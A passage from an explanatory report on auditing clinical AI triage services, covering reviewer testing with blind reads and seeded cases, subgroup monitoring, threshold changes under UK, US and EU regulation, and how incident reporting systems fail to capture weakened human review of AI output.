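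Kelly and colleagues found that the women attending varied so much from week to week that gradual changes in the AI were hard to detect. Action limits should therefore be based on the service's own past variation if that is wider than the formula predicts. A run of eight weeks on the same side of the average is also worth investigating, because it can reveal a drift too small to cross a limit.

### Testing the reviewers

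Services that keep a second read often track how many of the AI's discharges the readers overturn. A fall in this override rate may mean that the AI has improved, or that the readers have begun to accept whatever it suggests.

Suppose the override rate falls from 30% in January to 15% in June. The service can use two tests to distinguish between possible explanations. The first is a blind read, in which another dermatologist assesses a random sample of the same cases without knowing what the AI or the first reader concluded. The second uses seeded cases, which are past cases with a confirmed diagnosis that the service adds to the ordinary worklist.

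| | January | June, if the AI has improved | June, if review has weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharges that second readers overturn | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Discharges that blind readers would overturn | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Seeded cancers that second readers find | 80% | 80% | 50% |

Blind reads need far fewer cases than a search for missed cancers. About 120 in each month would usually be enough to distinguish 30% from 15%. But blind reads aren't always conclusive. If managers have told all the dermatologists to be less cautious, the blind readers will overturn fewer cases too. Seeded cases have a known answer, so they would show whether the readers were now missing cancers.

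The override rate also may not fall when the AI improves. After the manufacturer updated DERM at two hospitals in 2022, second readers overturned a slightly larger share of its discharges, even though the number of cancers they found fell from 12 to none.

A small number of seeded cases gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20, her detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so she may be excellent or may be missing nearly half. With 80 found out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. A service should pool the results of all its reviewers before drawing conclusions, and should not discipline anyone based on 20 cases.

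The choice of cases matters as much as their number. A reviewer who catches an obvious melanoma has shown only that they are paying attention. The most useful cases to seed are cancers that the AI has previously labelled benign, because the second read is meant to catch these. Manufacturers hold more of them than any single hospital, so the contract should require the manufacturer to supply some.

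Seeding also makes cancer more common in the worklist. With the earlier skin pathway figures, adding 20 seeded cancers to 1,000 benign labels raises the share of cancers from one in 286 to about one in 43. This may make reviewers more alert, so they probably perform a little better in the audit than they do every day. Staff should know that seeding happens, but not when. The software must remove each seed before it generates a letter or takes up a clinic appointment.

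### Comparing patient groups

An overall miss rate can hide a much higher one in a small group, and the groups of most concern usually have the least data. At the 2% to 4% share that Skin Analytics gives for DERM, people with the two darkest skin types would account for 100 to 200 of the invented service's 5,000 discharges a year. Even if the service checked all of them, it would need at least seven years to reach 1,500. Skin cancer is also rare in this group, so a low miss rate would be weak evidence that the AI can recognise it.

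Very large studies have the same difficulty. Kelly and colleagues analysed mammograms from 115,973 women but could not show that the AI's sensitivity was close to the first human reader's for women of mixed ethnicity or women in the most deprived areas, because those groups included so few cancers.

Missing data is easier to fix. In the 2021–22 DERM data, Birmingham staff did not record skin type for 53% of lesions, while West Suffolk staff omitted it for one of 1,351. An auditor who finds a gap like Birmingham's should ask the hospital to change its form before making any comparison.

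A service can also compare groups on measures for which it has plenty of data, such as how often photographs are unusable, how often the AI defers, and how long patients wait for the clinician. If photographs of dark skin are unusable twice as often, the service can learn this in months. A service that compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm, so it can check a finding against the next quarter's data and send the affected group to clinicians in the meantime.

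### Acting on a failed check

The specification should state in advance how to respond to each failure and name someone with the authority to order that response. Otherwise, the people who discover a failure have to argue for extra clinics while patients continue through the pathway.

| What the audit finds | First response |
|---|---|
| The AI misses more cancers than the limit allows | Restore the second read for every AI discharge |
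| The misses cluster in one group or on one camera | Lower coverage by sending those cases to clinicians |
| Reviewers miss seeded cases | Cap the workload, then retest |
| The threshold is wrong, cases are missing, or nobody knows the cause | Suspend the AI's decisions and send every case to a clinician |

These responses need staff. Restoring the second read would add 5,000 reviews a year. That is 57 four-hour sessions, or about one a week, based on the earlier estimate that one dermatologist can review 88 cases per session. NHS England's 2024 report suggests matching the response to the size of the fall in performance, from more frequent sampling up to a temporary second read of every case.

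Stopping the AI does not help patients it has already discharged. Suppose its negative predictive value for melanoma falls to 98% and the service takes 109 days to notice, as in the simulation. In that time the AI discharges about 1,500 patients, of whom 30 have a melanoma instead of the usual three. Dermatologists need to re-examine the stored photographs of everyone the AI has discharged since the last satisfactory audit, starting with the highest scores.

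The service then needs to find out why each cancer was missed. For DERM, a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert decides whether the lesion was unsuitable for the AI or looked unusual, or whether the miss came from a technical fault or a weakness in the software. In two cases that Thomas and colleagues report, the melanoma lay beneath the skin and had not changed its surface. The panel concluded that those lesions had never been suitable for the service. The right remedy for such cases would be better checks before the photograph is taken, rather than a lower threshold.

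### When a new threshold is a new product

A hospital can usually take any of the responses in the table without the manufacturer's permission, because each one leaves more decisions to clinicians. Changing the threshold inside the software is different, because the evidence for a device applies to particular settings. If the instructions offer a range, the hospital can choose a setting within it and update its own safety case. The manufacturer has not assessed the device at settings outside that range.

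A new threshold changes how many cancers the device misses, so the manufacturer may need fresh approval for the change. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid repeated applications with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what could go wrong. It might allow the manufacturer to reset the threshold at each hospital if sensitivity on a set number of local cases stays above 95%. It could not allow the manufacturer to turn an advisory device into one that discharges patients, because the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

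In the EU, the notified body must approve changes to a class III device that could affect its safety or performance. The AI Act will add a provision similar to the FDA's plan when the Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2028. If the manufacturer specified a change in advance and the original assessment covered it, the change will not count as a "substantial modification" or require a new assessment. A hospital that makes a substantial modification will take on the manufacturer's duties.

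UK law has no equivalent plan. When manufacturers significantly change a device, they report the change to the independent body that certified it. The MHRA has so far published only joint principles with the FDA and Canada's regulator, but its promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices may fill the gap.

Planning ahead for a new threshold is worth the effort. The Google team in London could correct its threshold after two weeks because the AI was not affecting anyone's care. But a live service whose supplier has no agreed plan for changing the threshold may have to either keep using a threshold known to be wrong or switch the AI off.

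### Who does the auditing

In all three regimes, an outside body checks the manufacturer more closely than anyone checks the hospital.

| | Who checks the manufacturer | Who checks the hospital's use of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK | An approved body, and the MHRA | The hospital itself. The CQC inspects care in general |
| US | The FDA, through inspections | The hospital itself. Accreditors check general standards, and federal hospitals also follow White House rules |
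| EU | A notified body, at least once a year | The hospital itself, under national rules. AI Act authorities will have a role from 2028 |

The most detailed results therefore come from manufacturers. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* summarises two years of DERM monitoring, from December 2023 to November 2025.

| Cancer | Target sensitivity | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
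| Melanoma | 95% | 97% | 1,889 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 95% | 98% | 2,334 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 90% | 98% | 5,420 |

DERM beat every target, and the samples are far larger than any hospital could collect. But a sensitivity of 97% means DERM failed to identify roughly 57 melanomas. For a deferral point, the number that matters is how many of those patients it would have sent home, and the summary doesn't separate them from those it referred under another label. In the 2021–22 data, a melanoma that DERM labelled as a different cancer counted as a miss for melanoma, although a dermatologist still saw the patient.

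The results also depend on which patients have a known outcome. After outside researchers criticised the 2021–22 evaluation, the DERM team accepted in its *Response* that the critics were partly right about attrition bias, which arises when patients drop out of the data before anyone confirms their diagnosis. The team argued that this did not substantially undermine the results.

More independent checking would help. Skin Analytics points out that its notified body reviews its safety reports, and NHS England has promised an independent group to advise on what data to collect. The need is growing because NHS England's South East region began rolling out AI skin cancer checks in October, which Skin Analytics calls the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history (*NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks*, 2026). A region could check 1,500 discharges much faster than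 one hospital.

### How many NHS systems have a safety case

Judging by their records, hospitals' own checks are poor. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), sent freedom of information requests to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards, the local bodies that plan and buy care. They asked how many digital systems each used and how many of those had the safety case reports that DCB0129 and DCB0160 call for. Of the 204 that replied, 178 gave usable figures, covering 14,747 deployments.

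Only 17.3% of deployments had both the manufacturer's report and the hospital's, and 70.1% had neither. At the median trust, about a quarter of systems had both. Thirteen organisations, including one trust with 50 systems, had both for every system, so full compliance is possible.

These figures cover all digital systems, and the rate for AI alone may be different. Trusts interpreted the question differently, with some counting three systems and one counting 1,115. A missing report doesn't prove that a system is unsafe, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the reports that existed. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services, which gives them an interest in stricter enforcement. But the shortfall is too large for these caveats to explain.

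The same researchers looked for the causes in a follow-up in BMJ Innovations, which BMJ Group summarised in August 2026. They analysed comments from the original replies and unpublished data on clinical safety officers' hours. Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average. With about 107 systems per trust, each full-time officer would have less than three working days a year for each system. That is probably an overestimate, because most officers do the work alongside another job, and 11 organisations had given it to a senior leader such as the chief nurse.

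The researchers also found that staff often misunderstood the standards, and that some organisations had no central list of their systems. Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. The researchers want the CQC to do this, which seems sensible, since it already inspects hospitals. Until it does, an auditor at a typical trust should first ask to see the safety case, because without one there may be no written deferral point to audit.

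## Reporting failures, and what incident reports show

Auditors look for failures, whereas staff file an incident report only if someone notices that a patient came to harm, or nearly did, and connects this to the software or to how it was used. Regulators rely heavily on these reports once a device is on sale, so failures that nobody has to report can go unnoticed for a long time.

In an invented case, a 66-year-old man has a chest CT scan on a Friday. The hospital's AI finds a small nodule in his lung, correctly applies its deferral threshold and sends the scan to the right person, the duty radiologist. She has 140 cases in a session that the hospital has capped at 88, and she doesn't reach his. On Monday a colleague starts a new list, and nobody goes back to the old one. Four months later the man returns, coughing up blood, and the cancer has spread.

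### Who has to report the unopened scan

| Route | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from Patient Safety Events (England) | NHS trusts, under their contract | Events that harmed a patient or could have | No single deadline for all events |
| MHRA (Great Britain) | Manufacturer | Serious incidents with a device | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
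| FDA | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 calendar days; 5 working days in urgent cases |
| FDA | Hospital | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| EU device law | Manufacturer | Serious incidents with a device | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Manufacturer | For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights law | Generally 15 days, in practice from August 2028 |

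In England, the hospital's staff would enter the case in their own risk management system, which passes it to the national NHS service, Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). According to HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, LFPSE's definition of a digital safety event expressly includes automation and AI, and covers any issue that could affect a clinical decision. The unopened scan should therefore be reported to LFPSE whether or not the software was at fault.

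Staff and patients can also report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. The scheme accepts reports about software only if the software is a medical device, so they can't use it to report an error by an AI scribe that the MHRA doesn't class as one. The legal deadlines apply to the manufacturer, which may never hear of the unopened scan unless the hospital contacts it.

If the man dies, a coroner may investigate. Coroners in England and Wales must write to anyone they believe should act to prevent similar deaths, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. A coroner can ask how many cases the radiologist had that day, which a device report may not prompt anyone to record.

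American hospitals must also report suspected device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer alone if they know who it is, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. They also send the FDA an annual summary. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even one that could be fatal if it recurred. Physicians' offices are exempt from these rules.

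A manufacturer has 30 days to report an event, counted from when it learns of it "from any source" (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*), which could include its own servers. If the manufacturer's log shows that deferred scans sit unopened for weeks, and it then hears that one of those patients was harmed, it would struggle to argue that it knew nothing.

Under EU device law, manufacturers must report serious incidents, and member states are asked to encourage clinicians and patients to report them too. Some countries, including Germany and France, require health professionals to report serious incidents. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. This rule could catch a pattern that isn't visible in any single case, but only if hospitals report the less serious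 cases.

### Why Article 73 adds little for medical devices

The AI Act's reporting rule at first looks broad enough to cover the unopened scan. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

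For medical devices, however, Article 73(10) removes everything on that list except breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this limit remains after the July amendments. EU legislators evidently wanted to avoid two reports of the same injury, since device law already covers harm to health. The man's delayed diagnosis would therefore be reportable only under device law, if at all. But if an AI system wrongly deferred fewer scans from one ethnic group than from others, that might be reportable under Article 73, because it could be unlawful discrimination.

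Article 73 of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes medical devices high-risk doesn't apply until 2 August 2028. Manufacturers of most AI devices therefore probably have nothing to report under Article 73 before then. Emergency triage software may be covered earlier, from 2 December 2027.

Even the full definition might not cover a failed review. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act doesn't define "incident" and described incidents in general as unplanned deviations in performance. In the invented case, the AI's performance didn't deviate.

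### When the software works and the review fails

Small changes to the invented case alter who would have to report it. The table gives the likely reporting duties if the patient came to serious harm.

| What went wrong | LFPSE | UK and EU device rules | FDA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software crashed and never sent the scan | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The worklist's design hid the scan below newer ones | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
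| The radiologist had too many cases and never opened it | Covered | Probably not covered | Arguable |
| The AI missed the nodule, and she agreed after two seconds | Covered, if anyone notices | Unclear | Unclear |

UK and EU rules treat a user's mistake as a device incident if the device's ergonomic features caused it. This covers a confusing worklist but not a shortage of radiologists. The FDA's definition, set out in LegalFix's *Section 803.3*, is wider. It says a device "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was or may have been a factor, and it lists user error among the possible reasons. A cautious hospital could report the unopened scan on that basis, but another could rely on a separate provision that excuses a report when a medically qualified person could reasonably conclude that the device played no part.

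The last row is the most worrying for a deferral point, because two safeguards failed and neither failure is clearly reportable. The manufacturer never promised that the AI would find every nodule, and if it declared a sensitivity of 95%, its instructions led users to expect some misses. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out not to have it. Nobody can tell from that one patient whether the device malfunctioned. If it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is plainly miscalibrated, but a system that collects reports one patient at a time won't reveal this.

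The quick review is even harder to fit into a device report. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong "normal" may not know she made a mistake, and months later the hospital may record the cancer as a late diagnosis. In England, general patient safety reporting is therefore the only route in the table that clearly covers a failed review when the software worked as designed. Many US states also require hospitals to report certain serious events, but their lists differ.

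### What analysts found in the FDA's reports

The FDA's public database holds the largest open collection of reports on AI devices. Three analyses show that few of these reports concern the people who review the AI's output.

| Analysis | What it counted | Problems with how people used the device |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 266 reports, 2015 to 2021 | 7% of reports |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 reports, 2010 to 2023 | No count, because the database doesn't track them |
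| Ren and colleagues | 903 devices, to August 2024 | 31 devices (3.4%) |

*More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023), an early study, examined 266 incident reports. According to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), 16% of them described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. Lyell and colleagues traced most of the events to the device, often to poor data going into it. The 7% that came from how the device was used were about four times as likely to involve harm as those traced to the device itself. That ratio rests on only about 19 reports of use problems, and people may be more inclined to report a user's mistake when it has hurt someone.

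Babic and colleagues had more reports but could learn less from them about human review. Two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. Neither works like a pathway in which difficult cases are referred from AI to a clinician. Manufacturers had classed 857 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Nothing in the families' accounts of the two deaths suggested that the device was to blame.

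The labels were often misleading in other ways. Many of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' errors. In one case, someone had used an expired cartridge of test strips. Every report also lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% lacked the date and 13% lacked the occupation. Without a place or a date, nobody can check a staff rota to see how busy the department was.

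*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted devices instead of reports. It combined the FDA's data with safety notices that manufacturers issued in 18 European countries, including the UK. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 12 of the 31 with a reported usage problem (39%) and 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment for other differences, devices with a reported usage problem had about 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no real difference.

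The usage category is also broad, covering any use that departs from what the manufacturer expected. It could include both a technician choosing the wrong setting and a radiologist no longer checking results. The figure of 31 devices is therefore not an estimate of how often review fails.

Ren and colleagues found neither an FDA report nor a European notice for 826 of the 903 devices. Yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices. A hospital that finds no reports about a product has therefore learned very little about whether it is safe.

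### The FDA's new database

All three analyses used MAUDE, the FDA's old database for devices. On 11 March 2026 the agency launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for every kind of product it regulates. It planned to move device reports into AEMS by the end of May, and Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, described the replacement of MAUDE as complete in early June. Manufacturers still submit device reports through the same channels.

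AEMS should make reports easier to find, and the FDA now aims to publish them in real time instead of quarterly. But the agency's announcement doesn't mention a marker for AI devices or a count of how often hospitals use each product. Researchers would still need to match reports by hand to the FDA's separate list of AI devices.

The codes for describing a problem have the same weakness. None of the 40 terms that reporters chose most often between June and October 2026 is specific to AI, according to openFDA, the agency's public data service. Reporters chose "Computer Software Problem" 10,231 times and a term meaning that no suitable code was available 13,293 times. An unopened scan might be reported under either term, or under a general term for a wrong procedure.

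The FDA has also stopped supporting some of the old codes, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), so anyone comparing reports from before and after the change should check which codes were dropped. A sudden fall in reports of one type of problem could mean only that its code is no longer supported.

### What HSSIB found in NHS reports

The best recent evidence on NHS reporting concerns electronic prescribing, which is not AI but has the same reporting routes. In May 2026 HSSIB published its investigation of the software that hospitals use to prescribe medicines and record each dose. Its investigators searched LFPSE and found 127 reports that staff had specifically linked to this software. That is very few, given that most acute hospitals in England have the software in at least part of the organisation and most inpatients receive medicines.

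Staff had also left many of the standard questions in the reports blank, and in some cases the investigators couldn't tell what had happened. HSSIB suggests that the person filing a report may not realise that the software played a part. Staff may also fear blame, or doubt that a report will change anything. The VA's inspectors found a similar gap when their search of a much larger reporting system returned no mention of AI.

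The MHRA told HSSIB that it had received no Yellow Card reports about electronic prescribing systems. One reason is that many of these systems, like many AI scribes, aren't registered as medical devices.

Even a simple, dangerous pattern of errors can take years to reach the people who could act on it. In 2019 a hospital pharmacist reported that staff were recording penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug listed next to it in an alphabetical menu. The national alert came in 2025, after patients with a penicillin allergy had received penicillin-based antibiotics. Some had life-threatening reactions, and at least one reportedly died. A gradual decline in the quality of second reads would be much harder to spot, because it leaves no wrong word in the record.

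HSSIB's report helps to explain why no national body enforces the digital safety standards. Staff at NHS England thought the CQC enforced them. The CQC told HSSIB that it doesn't, and that it might confirm a safety case exists but would be unlikely to assess it. Its inspectors look mainly at outcomes, so if nobody links an error to the software, they may never examine the software's safety. In 2022, HSSIB's predecessor asked the CQC to consider checking these standards, and HSSIB has now made a similar recommendation.

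Several manufacturers told the investigators that responsibility for a system's safety passes to the hospital once the hospital has configured it. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must approve changes to safety-critical software. Similarly, when a hospital sets an AI system's deferral threshold, neither party may take responsibility for a failure. The manufacturer could blame the hospital's setting, while the hospital could assume that the manufacturer will report the failure.

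HSSIB's investigation of AI scribes may produce more direct evidence. It will look at how the tools have contributed to harm in adult hospital care and who local and national staff believe is accountable. In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, HSSIB says it expects to publish in summer 2027 and warns that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to give confidence that anyone is identifying new risks.

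European cases are harder to study because manufacturers send their reports to national authorities, and the EU has no public collection of individual reports comparable to the FDA's. The safety notices that Ren and colleagues gathered are the nearest equivalent, but manufacturers issue them when they take action on a product. The notices therefore don't cover problems that the manufacturer can't correct, such as a hospital giving its radiologists too many scans.

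### Do any reports record workload weakening a deferral point?

No report described in these analyses records a heavy workload weakening a clinician's review of AI output. It is reasonable to infer that this happens in live services, based on experiments, what is known about busy clinicians, and incidents that resemble parts of the problem.

Five documented cases come closest, and each lacks something essential.

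| Case | What resembles the problem | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitoring platform, US | Emergency alerts didn't reach the intended staff | The software failed, not the review |
| Heart scan analysis, US | An analyst's mistake led to a false negative | Any account of the analyst's workload |
| GP record summary, London | A person spotted the AI's error, but it stayed in the record | Evidence that workload caused the distraction |
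| Language model advice, Kenya | Harmful advice reached the final notes | Workload, and proof of harm to patients |
| Paused medicine, England | Staff never completed a waiting task, and the patient died | AI |

The first two cases come from the reports that Babic and colleagues read. In the first, the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely, twice failed to deliver emergency alerts. Nobody was seriously harmed. Device reporting was built to catch technical handoff failures like these.

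In the second, a patient received a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis in January 2019 but later developed serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result was wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst, not the software. It still filed the case as a device injury, so human errors do sometimes get reported. But the report gives no reason for the analyst's mistake, which may have been due to carelessness, poor training or a heavy workload.

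The London case became public through the press. Fortune reported in July 2025 that a man without diabetes had been invited to diabetic eye screening after an AI tool put false diagnoses into a summary of his medical record. An NHS representative told Fortune that a member of staff had noticed the error but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Human review failed in this case, but the distraction could have come from a heavy workload or from a single interruption on a quiet day.

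The Kenyan evidence also came from a review of records rather than from incident reports. Reviewers examined 1,469 visits at 16 primary care clinics and judged that a language model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that in 67 of the 115, more than half, the advice appeared in the final notes of the clinicians who were meant to catch it. In the same review, existing risks to the patient were fully mitigated in 118 visits, so the tool may have prevented about as many problems as it introduced. The study is most useful here as a comparison of methods, because reviewers found 67 failures of clinician review, and probably few of these would have become incident reports.

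In the English case, staff paused an older man's anticoagulant because he had a nosebleed. They intended to restart the drug after his procedure, but the prescribing system had no prompt to review the pause, and nobody restarted it. Two days later he had a stroke and died. As with the unopened scan, a task was waiting for a clinician and nothing drew attention to it. HSSIB established these details by investigating the individual case, which can't be done through LFPSE's forms.

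### Why the absence of reports proves little

The absence of erosion from hundreds of reports is some evidence that it is uncommon, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the people best placed to report erosion are the least likely to notice it. A dermatologist who has gradually stopped studying "benign" photographs has no single event to report. Babic and colleagues describe a similar gap with a hypothetical triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The problem would go unreported because no one would call it a malfunction.

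When a report does exist, hindsight distorts it. Once a patient is known to have cancer, the nodule on the scan looks obvious, and an investigator may conclude that any competent radiologist would have found it. Hindsight can also bias a report in the radiologist's favour. A radiologist who has missed a cancer will naturally remember how busy she was, but may forget the equally busy days when she missed nothing.

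The lack of a denominator is the most serious problem. Suppose a hospital defers 20,000 scans a year and finds ten failed reviews, eight of them in sessions that exceeded the cap. The table shows why these counts may not be strong evidence against heavy workloads.

| | Scans in overloaded sessions | Failure rate | Scans in other sessions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sessions are overloaded | 16,000 | 8, or 1 in 2,000 | 4,000 | 2, or 1 in 2,000 |
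| Few sessions are overloaded | 4,000 | 8, or 1 in 500 | 16,000 | 2, or 1 in 8,000 |

The ten incident reports would be identical in the two hospitals, even though overload made no difference to failures in the first and failures were 16 times as common in overloaded sessions in the second.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in a device's training data, its performance and the conditions in which hospitals use it. These updates would help to reveal software that is getting worse, but they would need to include measures of human review, such as how many planted cancers reviewers find, to reveal a decline in the reviewers.

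### What a report would need to contain

To show that workload weakened a deferral point, a report on the unopened scan would need:

- the AI's output, the deferral rule in force, and confirmation that the AI sent the scan correctly
- the name of the person responsible for the scan, and when anyone first opened it
- the number of cases in the session, the time available and the hospital's cap
- the opinion of another radiologist who read the scan among ordinary ones, with enough time and without knowing the outcome
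- the number of similar scans in busy and quiet sessions, and how many of each went wrong

A good event log supplies the first two items. The staff rota and worklist supply the third, if the hospital saves them before they change. The blind reading matters mainly when someone opened the scan, because it distinguishes a nodule that a rushed reader missed from one that almost any reader would have missed. The last item can't come from one report, so the hospital has to calculate it from its full records.

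Staff can already enter much of this in the free-text boxes on the LFPSE and FDA forms. At a minimum, they should give the product's name and version, the event number from the log, and the number of cases the clinician had. An investigator can then at least find the other records.

Even complete reports would not show whether a heavy workload itself causes reviews to fail, because busy sessions may also contain harder cases or fall at night, when fewer colleagues are available to help. A hospital that can afford extra radiologists for only some of its overloaded sessions could choose those sessions at random and compare how often reviews fail with and without the extra staff. Failed reviews are rare, so several hospitals would probably have to pool their figures, or use planted cases to get an answer sooner.
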